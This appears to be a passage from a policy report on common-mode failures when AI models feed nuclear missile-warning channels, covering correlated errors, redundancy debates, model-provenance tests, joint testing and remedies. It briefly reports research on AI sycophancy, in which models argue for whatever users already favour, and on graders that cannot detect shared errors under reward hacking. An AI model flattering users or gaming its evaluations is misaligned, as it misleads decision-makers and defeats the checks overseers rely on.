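Three analysts offer little protection if they all accept the same model's mistakes. If each analyst, working alone, misjudges 5 per cent of events, and their errors are independent, all three will misjudge the same event about once in every 8,000 events.

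In this invented example, the three analysts now all use the same AI model, which is wrong about 2 per cent of events. Each analyst has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong when the model is wrong and a 3 per cent chance when it is right. Each analyst's error rate falls from 5 to 4.1 per cent, but all three are wrong together on about one event in 230, which is 35 times as often as before.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in experiments that AI advice can make people's choices more alike, even though the AI tended to offer arguments for whatever the user already favoured. Choices converged more when the AI raised more objective facts. Some of this convergence is desirable, because well-informed people should agree more often. Researchers therefore need to count shared mistakes to find out whether analysts have become a weaker check.

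In *Tool and Trainer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 576 medical novices who learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first experiment, some novices had AI help during training, some while diagnosing patients' scans, some during both and some not at all. Help during training made novices more accurate, even when they later worked without AI. But they also shared more mistakes with one another than novices who had help only while diagnosing.

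In the second experiment, by contrast, AI help during earlier diagnoses improved the novices' later unaided work and reduced the mistakes they had in common. Shared AI therefore does not always lead people to make the same mistakes, and the timing of the help seems to matter. For a warning system, the first result is a reason to look at how analysts learned their job, because switching off the AI in the duty room might not restore their independence if they had all trained with it.

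Consulting several models is only a partial remedy. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews earlier research indicating that extra advisers help most when their opinions are independent, and that a majority can pressure people to conform. An analyst who got the same wrong answer from three chatbots might be harder to dissuade than one who got it from a single chatbot.

### The forecasting study

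*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether AI models from different companies make similar errors and whether those errors pass to people. It used forecasting questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, with 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average barely changed when Spiro removed the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are close to a single source, and notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

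Part of that 0.77 comes from how Spiro measures an error, which is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome, and this alone produces a correlation. For two forecasters whose guesses have nothing to do with each other or with the outcome,

r = Var(outcome) / (Var(outcome) + Var(forecast))

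If half the events happen and both forecasters pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. The models forecast much better than random guessing, so their errors may still be closely related. But the 0.77 figure can't be used in the formula for two warning channels, which requires a correlation calculated separately for attacks and for peaceful conditions.

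The second part found no clear evidence that the models had influenced people. Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts just before November 2022, when ChatGPT was launched, with its first forecasts after 1 February 2023, on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. However, both the crowd and the models could have been moving towards the truth. After controlling for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed 2.3 per cent of its distance from the models' forecasts, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

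This null result does not rule out that using AI moves people's forecasts towards the models'. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 per cent away from the models to 7.3 per cent towards them. A study this large would have only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. They also could not have consulted the three models in February 2023, because none had been released.

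A third test compared people's errors with the models' errors by topic. The correlation across five topics fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's launch to −0.28 afterward, when it should have risen if people were absorbing the models' biases. With only five topics, this change could easily be chance. Spiro suggests that the earlier correlation was high because models had learned existing human biases from their training text. In that case, an analyst and a model could make the same mistake without the analyst consulting the model.

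### When everyone expects someone else to check

Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear facilities could make them less secure. The argument applies to any organisation that adds people or tools to catch mistakes, and it has three parts.

An extra component can introduce a fault that disables all the others. Adding engines to an aircraft makes it less likely that they will all fail separately, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, an extra guard could be an insider who helps the attackers. In a warning centre, an AI assistant installed on every desk as an additional check could introduce this kind of fault.

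People also do less when they believe others will do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. In a warning system, an analyst might assume engineers had tested the model, while the engineers assumed an analyst would catch its mistakes.

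Sagan's remaining concern was overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel safer. A government that trusted AI to screen out false alarms might accept less evidence before acting, or allow less time to decide.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had measured how strong these effects were, and that Sagan's result depended on the assumptions in his model. If each of n people has a chance e of catching an error, and they miss errors independently, then

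P(at least one catches it) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Sagan's example starts with a chance of 75 per cent for one person and subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's chance for each person added. Bunn multiplied the chance by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. Applied to people checking a report, these assumptions give:

| People checking | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
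| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Only Sagan's version fails. Bunn also pointed out that extra people can make each person more effective, for example by making it possible to require two people for every critical task. He recommended collecting data from realistic exercises.

Even the most optimistic column assumes that people miss errors independently. If they all read the same AI summaries, and 10 per cent of those omit the decisive evidence, they can catch at most 90 per cent of errors, no matter how many people check.

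Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* reports two other criticisms of Sagan's argument: Yellman thought it overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubted whether extra guards counted as redundancy, since one guard may be unable to do the whole job. Ghaffarzadegan then simulated a growing guard force. With insiders present, security rose at first and then fell as guards were added, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline on its own, but left the system more vulnerable to insiders. The simulation kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their number grew, so it is mainly a warning against adding checkers without adding supervision.

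Experiments on automation give some support to the concern about shirking. According to Stein, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation failed to flag. People made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, but merely following a procedure did not protect them in the same way.

### Recording the human judgement first

One remedy is for analysts to record their own judgement before they see the software's verdict. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

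Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. They calculated the procedure's results by pairing people's unaided answers rather than running it live. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points, and required a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

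For missile warning, the cases in which the AI is wrong matter most, and there the separate procedure did worse. Its accuracy was 11.9 points lower than that of people who received the AI's advice. It won overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. The difference is clearest in cases where the first person and the AI disagreed:

| Who decides after the disagreement | Rejects the AI when it is wrong | Rejects the AI when it is right |
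|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 80% | 66% |
| A second person, without seeing it | 47% | 29% |

The first person mostly kept the original answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. This person therefore rejected many of the AI's mistakes, but was only 1.2 times as likely to reject its answer when it was wrong as when it was right, so a rejection was very weak evidence of a mistake. The second person was 1.6 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, which made a rejection better evidence, though still weak.

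The second person also chose the wrong answer 53 per cent of the time without influence from the AI. A likely reason is that the cases that misled the AI were hard for people too, the same effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for computer programs. People can therefore still make the same mistakes as the AI even when judging separately prevents them from copying it.

The confirmation tree accepts any answer on which the first person and the AI agree. This may be reasonable for routine diagnoses, but in a warning centre, a false alarm that both accepted would pass without a second look. A centre would need to change this rule, and could instead treat agreement on an attack as a reason to examine the original sensor data.

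Staff would also have to follow the procedure under pressure. Norman warns that dedicated workers bypass safety measures that slow their work. An analyst with only two minutes might enter a careless first answer just to see the software's assessment. Timestamps would show which came first, but not whether the analyst had thought about the evidence.

### A human in the loop

US Strategic Command has promised to keep a human "in the loop", but this alone does not guarantee an independent check because the promise does not cover how that person reaches a judgement. The analyst who wrote about the Chinese ship was in the loop, and so were the people who prepared to board it. The officials who stopped the operation were a more independent check because they examined the intelligence behind the report.

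The same officer could therefore be an independent check in one warning and a weak one in another. If the officer looks at the satellite picture and decides that it shows a cloud before learning that the software has reported a missile, the conference gets a second judgement. But an officer who sees the word "missile" first, and has three minutes to respond, may only be able to approve the software's result.

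## Can the independence of warning channels be audited?

An audit can show that two warning channels share a part or make the same mistake. It cannot prove that they would err independently during a nuclear attack, because nobody has a recording of such an attack to test them on. No published audit of this kind covers nuclear warning channels, so the examples here come from other fields or use invented numbers.

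Knowing whether two channels share parts is not enough to tell whether they will fail together. Two classifiers might use the same software to draw maps and never make a joint error because of it. But in 1990, four mathematics programs (MACSYMA, Maple, Mathematica and Reduce) gave the same incorrect results, although different companies had developed them in different programming languages. That example comes from *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an Idaho National Laboratory report on reactor software.

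### Records of what each channel depends on

A dependency record lists everything that went into a channel and where it came from: recordings, simulators, labels, starting weights, software libraries, suppliers and staff. Weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and a developer who adapts an existing model starts from that model's weights. The auditor compares the records of two channels and looks for entries in common.

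The record has to go back further than the direct suppliers. In this invented example, different contractors built the two classifiers:

| Part | Infrared channel | Radar channel | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Firm A | Firm B | No |
| Real recordings | Satellite archive | Radar archive | No |
| Simulated attacks | Firm A's own runs of simulator X | Bought from Firm C, which ran simulator X | Yes |
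| Labels | Firm A's analysts | Radar site staff | No |
| Starting weights | Public image model | Random | No |

A list of direct suppliers would show no overlap. Firm B bought finished radar tracks and may not know how Firm C made them, so the auditor would have to ask Firm C to find the shared simulator.

This method needs every supplier to cooperate, but it requires no testing and no knowledge of the right answers. An auditor can compare the plans for two classifiers before anyone has built them, when replacing a simulator is still cheap.

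Auditors who rely on records will miss whatever people did not write down. Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that the descriptions accompanying a model are only as reliable as its distributor. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can prove that two model files are identical, but any change to the weights changes the hash, so it cannot link a model to an altered copy. The developer of a foundation model may also keep its training data secret. And nobody would have predicted from records the faults shared by Knight and Leveson's separately written radar programs.

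### Tests for a common origin

When records are missing, the models themselves can provide evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests of whether two language models were trained independently. Under the paper's narrow definition, two models are independent if they began training from separate random weights, even if developers trained both on the same data or trained one on the other's output.

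The tests work because the order of the thousands of units in a neural network layer is arbitrary. A developer could rearrange the units, along with their connections, and the model would give the same output. So if two models started from different random weights, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than any other unit in that layer. But in an adapted copy of a model, the units normally keep their positions. The tests pair each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and check whether their positions match. If far more positions match than chance would predict, the models almost certainly have a common origin.

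Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained further, on more than a third as much text as the original. A second version of the test works across different architectures and can locate individual layers that a developer copied, but its error rate has no mathematical guarantee.

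Later tests require different kinds of access. Thakur and Khoury also compare weights, and their method separated related from unrelated models perfectly in small controlled tests. The method Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues describe in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) does not need the second model's weights. Language models retain recent training examples better than early ones, so if a second model also retains the first model's later examples better, it probably derives from the first. For all but six of the more than 40 adapted models tested, the probability of such a pattern arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text replies from the suspect model, but assumes that nobody has altered the model to avoid detection.

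| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both models' weights, and matching architectures |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | One model's training data in order, and the ability to query the other |
| *Stemma* | One model's probabilities for the next word, and text replies from the other |

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) says that many methods of this kind rely on rules of thumb and have no statistical guarantee. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) says that tests without access to the weights may also show only that two models are related, not which one came from the other. This limitation matters in a copyright dispute but matters little in a warning system, because related models could share a flaw whether one came from the other or both came from a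 common ancestor.

The last two tests in the table work with text, so they would be better suited to the chatbots that analysts consult than to a radar classifier. Comparing weights could work for classifiers adapted from a public image model, since Thakur and Khoury found that the pattern their method relies on also appears in image and speech networks. Software that isn't a neural network has no layers of weights to compare.

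Passing these tests is weak evidence that two models will avoid joint errors. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same text and varied only the starting weights and the order of the data. Their tests classed the pair as independent, which was correct under their definition. But if the training text had contained a wrong label, both models could have learned it. Thakur and Khoury likewise count a "student" model as unrelated to its teacher if it started from fresh weights, even when it reproduces every one of the teacher's answers, including the mistakes.

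Failing the tests does not prove joint errors either. CodeLlama is an adapted version of Llama 2, yet in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. A common origin is therefore a good reason to test two channels together, and the test has to measure their errors directly.

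### Running both channels on the same events

In a joint test, the auditor collects events that both sensors observed and whose true cause is known, runs both channels on each event, and counts the events that both got wrong. This reveals joint errors whatever their cause, including errors caused by assumptions that nobody recorded.

A few thousand test cases can be enough to detect correlated errors when models err often. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examined 4,264 questions that several language models had all answered. Independent errors would have produced about 45 shared mistakes, but the models shared 282. In that study, about 9 per cent of all answers were wrong. Two warning channels that each err once in 1,000 events, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, would average only 0.4 joint errors in a test of the same size, so the auditor would most likely see none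 and learn almost nothing about whether the channels are independent.

If the true rate of joint errors is q, then

P(no joint error in n trials) = (1 − q)ⁿ

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the joint error rate, q, is below some value, testers need enough trials that the probability of seeing no joint errors would be only 5 per cent if q equalled that value. This takes about 3/q trials without a joint error. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials, or 4.7 million if one joint error occurs.

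Even independent channels could fail this test. If each errs once in 1,000 events, both err by chance about once in a million events. In 3 million trials, they make three joint errors on average and have only a 5 per cent chance of making none. A more realistic aim would be to show that joint errors are less than twice as common as independence would produce. That would take about 6 million trials, if the channels made the expected six joint errors.

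Refuting independence takes far fewer trials than confirming it. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the same channels would make 101 joint errors per million events, and 30,000 trials would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one. Independent channels would have only a 3 per cent chance of making a joint error in that many trials, so observing one would be good evidence against independence.

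In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Those figures assume that the system handles ten inputs a second. If it received only one input a day in use, and could process each test input in a tenth of a second, the test would take 1.3 years.

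A missile-warning classifier is closer to the slow system because it judges separate events. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could replay 3 million recorded events in three and a half days, but obtaining the recordings would take much longer. The Space Force follows 6,500 possible missile events a month, so collecting 3 million would take 38 years. At about five real launches a month, collecting 3 million of those would take 50,000 years. Both figures count infrared events, and radars would have observed only some of them. Somebody also has to determine the correct answer for each event, which Butler and Finelli note can take longer than running the test.

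The events must also resemble those the channels will face. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that a reliability estimate is valid only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. They knew of no way to transfer a measurement from one environment to another. This is another reason a peacetime archive is a poor guide to how the channels would perform in a crisis.

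One variation on joint testing makes better use of limited data by giving more weight to joint failures on easy questions, because two competent models have little reason to fail there unless they share a weakness. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 18 language models from six families. In pairs that scored higher on this measure, one model tended to approve the other's wrong answers more readily, with a correlation of about 0.5. The method could help an auditor find the cause of joint errors, but officers who rely on agreement between channels also need to know about joint errors on hard events.

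Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model two contradictory statements, such as "this object will land in Canada" and "this object will not land in Canada". One of the statements must be false, so two models that both accept the pair share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. In their tests, the method identified between 5 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and on how they obtained each model's verdict. It misses every case in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. A carefully trained classifier would seldom contradict itself, so finding no contradictions would be little reassurance that two classifiers don't share errors.

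### Corrupting one part on purpose

Joint testing may reveal shared mistakes without revealing their source. Auditors can look for the source through fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt one part of the system and observe which channels change their answers. They have to do this on a copy, because NORAD set off a second false warning in June 1980 while searching its live system for the faulty chip that had caused the first.

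The test is quick for a part that runs while the classifier is in use, such as a library that cleans sensor data. A simulator affects a classifier only through training, so engineers have to retrain both classifiers with the altered simulator. Because retraining itself changes some answers at random, they also have to retrain both without the fault for comparison.

An audit on 10,000 recorded launches might produce these invented results, after subtracting the random changes:

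| Injected fault | Infrared answers that change | Radar answers that change | Launches on which both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong satellite calibration | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Library replaces missing values with zeros | 60 | 80 | 1 |
| Simulated motors burn 20 seconds too briefly | 210 | 190 | 120 |

The library affects both channels, but on different launches, so it would cause few joint errors. The simulator is far more dangerous because its effects on the two channels coincide on 120 launches. If those effects were unrelated, they would coincide on about four.

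Fault injection requires the most access of the four methods, because the auditor must alter the parts and retrain the models. It also tests only the faults the auditor thinks of. Shortening the simulated burn shows that both classifiers depend on the simulator for burn times, but it does not show whether the simulator's current burn times are correct.

### When the shared simulator also makes the test

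Suppose the simulator makes a new missile's burn too short. Both contractors train their classifiers on the simulator's output. The government has no recordings of this missile, so it generates the acceptance test with the same simulator. Both classifiers pass because the test contains the same error as their training data.

A little algebra shows why nothing in the results would give the error away. Let t be the true burn time, c the simulator's error, and u₁ and u₂ the errors peculiar to each classifier:

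infrared estimate − radar estimate = (t + c + u₁) − (t + c + u₂) = u₁ − u₂

infrared estimate − test answer = (t + c + u₁) − (t + c) = u₁

The shared error c cancels in both lines. The auditor cannot find it by comparing the classifiers with each other or with the test.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for groups of AI models that grade other models' work. The graders' scores and disagreements cannot identify an error common to all of them without an outside reference or further assumptions. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of AI models that simulate users in different countries, found that 58 per cent of the variation in error was common to all the simulators. Adding the same error to every simulator left their measured disagreement unchanged.

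More simulated trials would not help. In the earlier example of the unfamiliar rocket, both classifiers misjudged the same 37 launches in every 10,000, and nearly all of those launches were unlike anything in the simulator. A test from the same simulator would contain only familiar launches, so its result would settle at one joint error in 10,000. With three million trials, that estimate would be very precise but still far too low.

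The auditor can use real launches as an outside reference for checking the channels. If the channels erred together on 37 of every 10,000 launches, the auditor would need about 810 real launches for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one joint error. At five launches a month, that would take more than 13 years, and ordinary launches might not reveal errors that arise only in an attack.

There are partial substitutes. A government can launch its own missiles, whose behaviour it knows, but this checks the sensors and the physics rather than its estimate of how a foreign missile behaves. Auditors can also generate the test with a second simulator. If the two simulators give different results, at least one is wrong. But if both use the same intelligence estimate, they may give the same wrong burn time.

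### Rare events, secrecy and updates

A method that finds shared errors in familiar data may fail on unfamiliar data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to identify which claims accepted by two models were false. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on other datasets. A large nuclear attack would differ from everyday launches at least as much as those datasets differed from one another.

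Secrecy limits who can carry out an audit. A joint test compares satellite data, radar data and the true cause of each event, and evidence of the true cause may come from a secret source. If different organisations protect these separately, few auditors could see all of them, and outsiders could not check the result. A successful audit would also produce a list of events that both channels misclassify, which would be useful to an attacker.

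Contractors may let an auditor query a model but withhold its weights, which the tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Thakur and Khoury require. Even where the government requires documentation, as in the Pentagon's solicitation for threat-fusion software, a supplier that adapts another company's foundation model may not know what that company trained it on.

Frequent updates make old evidence less relevant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. This becomes slow. In their data from a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

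Auditors could replay the whole archive of events through an AI model after each update. But if developers kept adjusting the model until it passed, the archive would gradually stop being a fair test. Models that continue learning in service would need even more attention. Valiaveedu (2026) argues in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* that engineers must map how each new iteration of such a model differs from the original.

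### How reactor engineers assess shared software

Nuclear power plants also rely on redundant channels, and the same software may run in several of them. According to Shorthill and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that analysts include common-cause failure whenever the same or similar software runs in several divisions of a system or in different systems. This includes supporting software such as operating systems and communication programs. Analysts don't first have to show that the shared software has caused a joint failure. The same default would be sensible for warning channels.

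Engineers review a plant's diversity by examining how much its main protection system differs from its backup. Shorthill and colleagues check whether programs share an input, a design or a functional requirement (what the software has to do). A shared requirement is easy to overlook in missile warning. Two classifiers with different sensors and suppliers still have the same requirement if both must recognise what the same intelligence estimate defines as a "missile".

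Their quantitative model then estimates how often a whole group of similar programs fails together:

joint failure probability = φ × failure probability of the group

Analysts set φ by grading seven defences from A (weak) to E (strong), including how much the inputs differ, how thorough the testing is and how well the staff are trained. If every grade is A, φ is 0.76, and if every grade is E, it is 0.00076. The industry often assumes that software fails once in 10,000 demands, which would put the joint failure probability between about 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 13 million, depending on the grades. The grades are judgements about design and working practices, not counts of joint failures. Satellites and radars would get a good grade for differing inputs, the defence with the largest effect on φ.

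Such a review can still find failures that designers overlooked. When the laboratory examined an early GE-Hitachi design for a reactor safety system, it identified two distinct common-cause software failures involving the voting devices that the company had added for protection, while GE-Hitachi's own analysis contained only one.

The lists of shared inputs, designs and requirements would transfer well to missile warning, but the numbers would not. Reactor protection software typically has to act when a measurement passes a set limit, so engineers know the right answer for every test. An unnecessary shutdown is usually safe, whereas no error by a warning system is safe. Reactor engineers also have little experience with AI in such roles. Valiaveedu describes the nuclear industry as "comparatively quiet" in deploying advanced systems, and wants analysts to treat AI as a source of dependent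 failures instead of assuming independence.

### A proposed framework for nuclear command systems

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard assessment for AI in American nuclear command systems and warhead maintenance. Strategic Command, the defence research agency DARPA, the agency responsible for the warheads and two Pentagon policy offices would write it together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would put it into practice.

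The memo focuses on AI that confidently presents false information, people who rely on AI too much, and attacks on AI software or its training data. Its tests would use data relevant to the task and operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests would reveal far more about human oversight than a promise to keep a person in the loop.

The memo does not mention common-mode failure or independence between warning channels, and its tests cover one AI system at a time. Two classifiers that each err once in 1,000 events would get the same results on these tests whether they erred together once per million events or 250 times. This gap would be fairly easy to close, because the memo describes its list of risks as incomplete. Each assessment could name the other channels that use the same data, model or simulator, and a simulated attack on a shared part could include every channel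 that depends on it.

The memo gives Strategic Command a leading role because it knows the operational conditions best. But if the command also supplied the assessors' picture of an enemy attack, the assessment would contain the same assumptions as the systems under test.

### What an audit can settle

| Claim about two channels | What would refute it | Best available support |
|---|---|---|
| They share no data, models or suppliers | One shared entry in their records | Complete records from every supplier |
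| Their models began from separate weights | A close match between the weights | No match, with full access to both models |
| A fault in a particular part affects only one channel | Both channels change when auditors corrupt the part | Only one changes, for the faults they tried |
| They err together on fewer than 1 in 100 real launches | Several joint errors in a short test | 300 launches without a joint error |
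| They would err independently in an attack | A known gap that misleads both | None that is sufficient |

One solid finding can generally refute a claim of independence, but supporting the claim takes wide access or a lot of data. Collecting the 300 launches would take about five years at five a month, provided that radars observed all of them and neither classifier changed much in that time. The result would apply only to launches like those in the test.

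Dual phenomenology depends on the last claim. Auditors can make it more credible by finding and removing shared parts, and by finding no joint errors in realistic trials. They cannot measure whether it holds, because every attack available for testing is simulated, and the simulation may contain the same mistake the audit is looking for.

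## What would keep the channels independent, and at what cost?

Breaking a link between two warning channels requires giving one of them information or methods that the other does not use. A second supplier or staggered updates may be worthwhile for other reasons, but neither corrects a mistake in a simulator used to train both channels.

The table uses the invented rocket example to compare the remedies. The example's two classifiers share a simulator that lacks 100 of 10,000 harmless launches. Each classifier misjudges 60 per cent of those 100 and 1 per cent of the rest, so they both get the same launch wrong about 37 times. The assumptions behind the other figures follow the table.

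| Change | Joint false alarms per 10,000 launches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37 | |
| Separate verdict for each sensor | 37 | More faint launches missed |
| Staff at one site read raw data first | 18 | Time and trained people |
| AI in the infrared channel only | 9 to 39 | More errors by the radar channel |
| Orbit check with fixed rules | 5 | Waiting until the motor stops |
| New supplier, same simulator | 37 | A second contract |
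| Separate simulators | 2 to 37 | A second simulator, more disagreements |
| Staggered updates | 37 | One channel runs older software |
| Linked channels count as one vote | 37, none of them counted as confirmation | Harder to confirm a real attack |

### Separate verdicts and raw data

Assessing each sensor's data separately before any fusion avoids the link between channels that a fusion model would create. In this system, officers would also see the classifiers disagree on the 244 launches where exactly one is wrong, a disagreement that a single fused score might hide. Separate assessment would not help with the other 37 launches, because both classifiers give the same wrong answer.

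Keeping the channels separate reduces sensitivity, because adding the two sensors' readings together detects some faint launches that separate thresholds miss. A warning centre could have both sensitivity and independence by using a fused model to draw attention to faint launches and separate classifiers to confirm them. This works only if the centre never counts the fused alert as an extra vote.

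Preserving the raw sensor data lets people assess a launch without relying on either classifier. If staff at one site examined the data before seeing any verdict, and recognised as harmless half of the launches that both classifiers had misjudged, 18 false alarms would remain. The staff would need regular practice to stay that accurate, and a submarine-launched missile might leave them no time to examine the data.

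Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends that leaders always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems still work without AI. But a backup that works without AI may still share components with the AI system. If both used the same software library to clean sensor data, one faulty update could disable both.

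### Fixed rules in one channel

Keeping AI out of the radar channel seems a reliable way to separate it from an infrared channel that uses AI. Suppose programmers write rules for the radar that mistake 3 per cent of familiar launches and 10 per cent of unfamiliar ones for an attack. The radar channel would make 307 errors instead of 159, but the two channels would both be wrong about the same launch only 9 times.

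That result depends on where the rules come from. If the programmers used the same intelligence estimate as the simulator, their rules might also fail on 60 per cent of unfamiliar launches. Joint errors would then rise to 39, slightly more than with AI in both channels.

A check based on orbital physics avoids the estimate altogether. Radar measures a rocket's speed and its distance r from the centre of the Earth. For an object coasting horizontally, at less than the speed of a circular orbit at that height, the lowest point of its path is

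distance of the lowest point from the Earth's centre = r × k / (2 − k), where k = (speed / circular orbit speed)²

A circular orbit at a height of 200 kilometres requires a speed of about 7.8 kilometres a second. If an object at that height is coasting horizontally at 7.2 kilometres a second, the lowest point of its orbit is roughly 1,500 kilometres beneath the Earth's surface, so it will come down. Real software would also have to handle objects that are climbing or descending, but it needs no examples of past attacks.

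If 90 of the 100 unfamiliar rockets were carrying satellites, and the check cleared all of them, joint false alarms would fall from 37 to about 5. But the check can't clear a rocket whose motor is still burning, and it depends on the radar measuring speed correctly. It would also clear a weapon that entered orbit and later braked to descend, so a cleared object should stay under observation.

### Different simulators, suppliers and update dates

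Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data to reduce the risk of mistakes from bad data. For the two-channel system, the benefit depends on how much the gaps in the data overlap. The classifiers would be wrong at the same time about twice if the two simulators had no gaps in common, and 20 times if half of the launches missing from one were also missing from the other.

A second simulator therefore needs its own evidence about foreign missiles. For instance, two teams of analysts could estimate burn times separately and compare results only after both had finished. This would double the work, and both teams might still rely on the same few observations. Changing the supplier but keeping the simulator wouldn't help in this example.

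Staggered updates help with faults that have not yet reached both channels. Suppose one faulty software update arrives each year and staff take an average of 20 days to discover the fault. If they install the update everywhere at once, both channels are faulty for about 20 days a year. If they install it on the radar channel 30 days later, the expected overlap falls to 4.5 days a year, assuming discovery times are exponentially distributed.

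The delay would be less useful for an update with a wrong burn time, because staff might not discover the mistake for years. It would also hold back good updates. If intelligence analysts identified a new missile, one channel would be unable to recognise it for a month.

### Counting linked channels as one vote

If a warning centre cannot remove a part that the channels share, it can count their agreement as one piece of evidence instead of two. Both classifiers would still classify 37 harmless launches as attacks, but officers would treat each case as a warning from one source.

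This rule would be too strict if it applied to everything the channels report, because with only two channels, they could never confirm a real attack. The simulator affects only how the classifiers label a rocket, so the channels could keep two votes on whether something is flying and share one vote on whether it is a missile. The other vote on whether it is a missile could come from the orbit check or from an officer who had read the raw data.

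Someone would have to decide which shared parts are critical. In the invented fault-injection audit, only the simulator had large effects on the same launches in both channels, so the channels would lose a vote only for sharing the simulator. A command that could lose a vote would have a reason not to look for shared parts, and that is a reason to have someone outside the command decide.

### Can training itself prevent joint errors?

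*Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether several accurate models can learn from one dataset without failing together. Cohen and colleagues measure this by the *conjunctive error*, the event that all k models misclassify the same input x. Let q be the probability that one model, trained on randomly drawn data, misclassifies x. If each model had its own independent dataset, all k would misclassify x with probability qᵏ. Cohen and colleagues aim to come close to that probability with a single dataset.

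The method trains the model k times on the same data, with fresh random choices each time. It works if the training procedure is *pointwise replicable*, a weaker form of replicability in which the same random choices almost always lead to the same prediction for x, even from different data. Let ρ be an upper limit on how often those predictions differ.

Replicability seems likely to make models more alike, but it has the opposite effect here. If the particular dataset hardly matters, most errors must come from the random choices. When q is below one half, no more than a share 2q of those choices usually lead to the wrong answer, so several models are unlikely all to draw bad ones. The main theorem states that, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

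P(all k models err on x) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 5 per cent and ρ at 1 in 10,000, the limit for two models is about 1.2 per cent. Using one model twice would give 5 per cent, and two models with separate datasets would give 0.25 per cent. The theorem's limit may not hold for up to 1 per cent of datasets.

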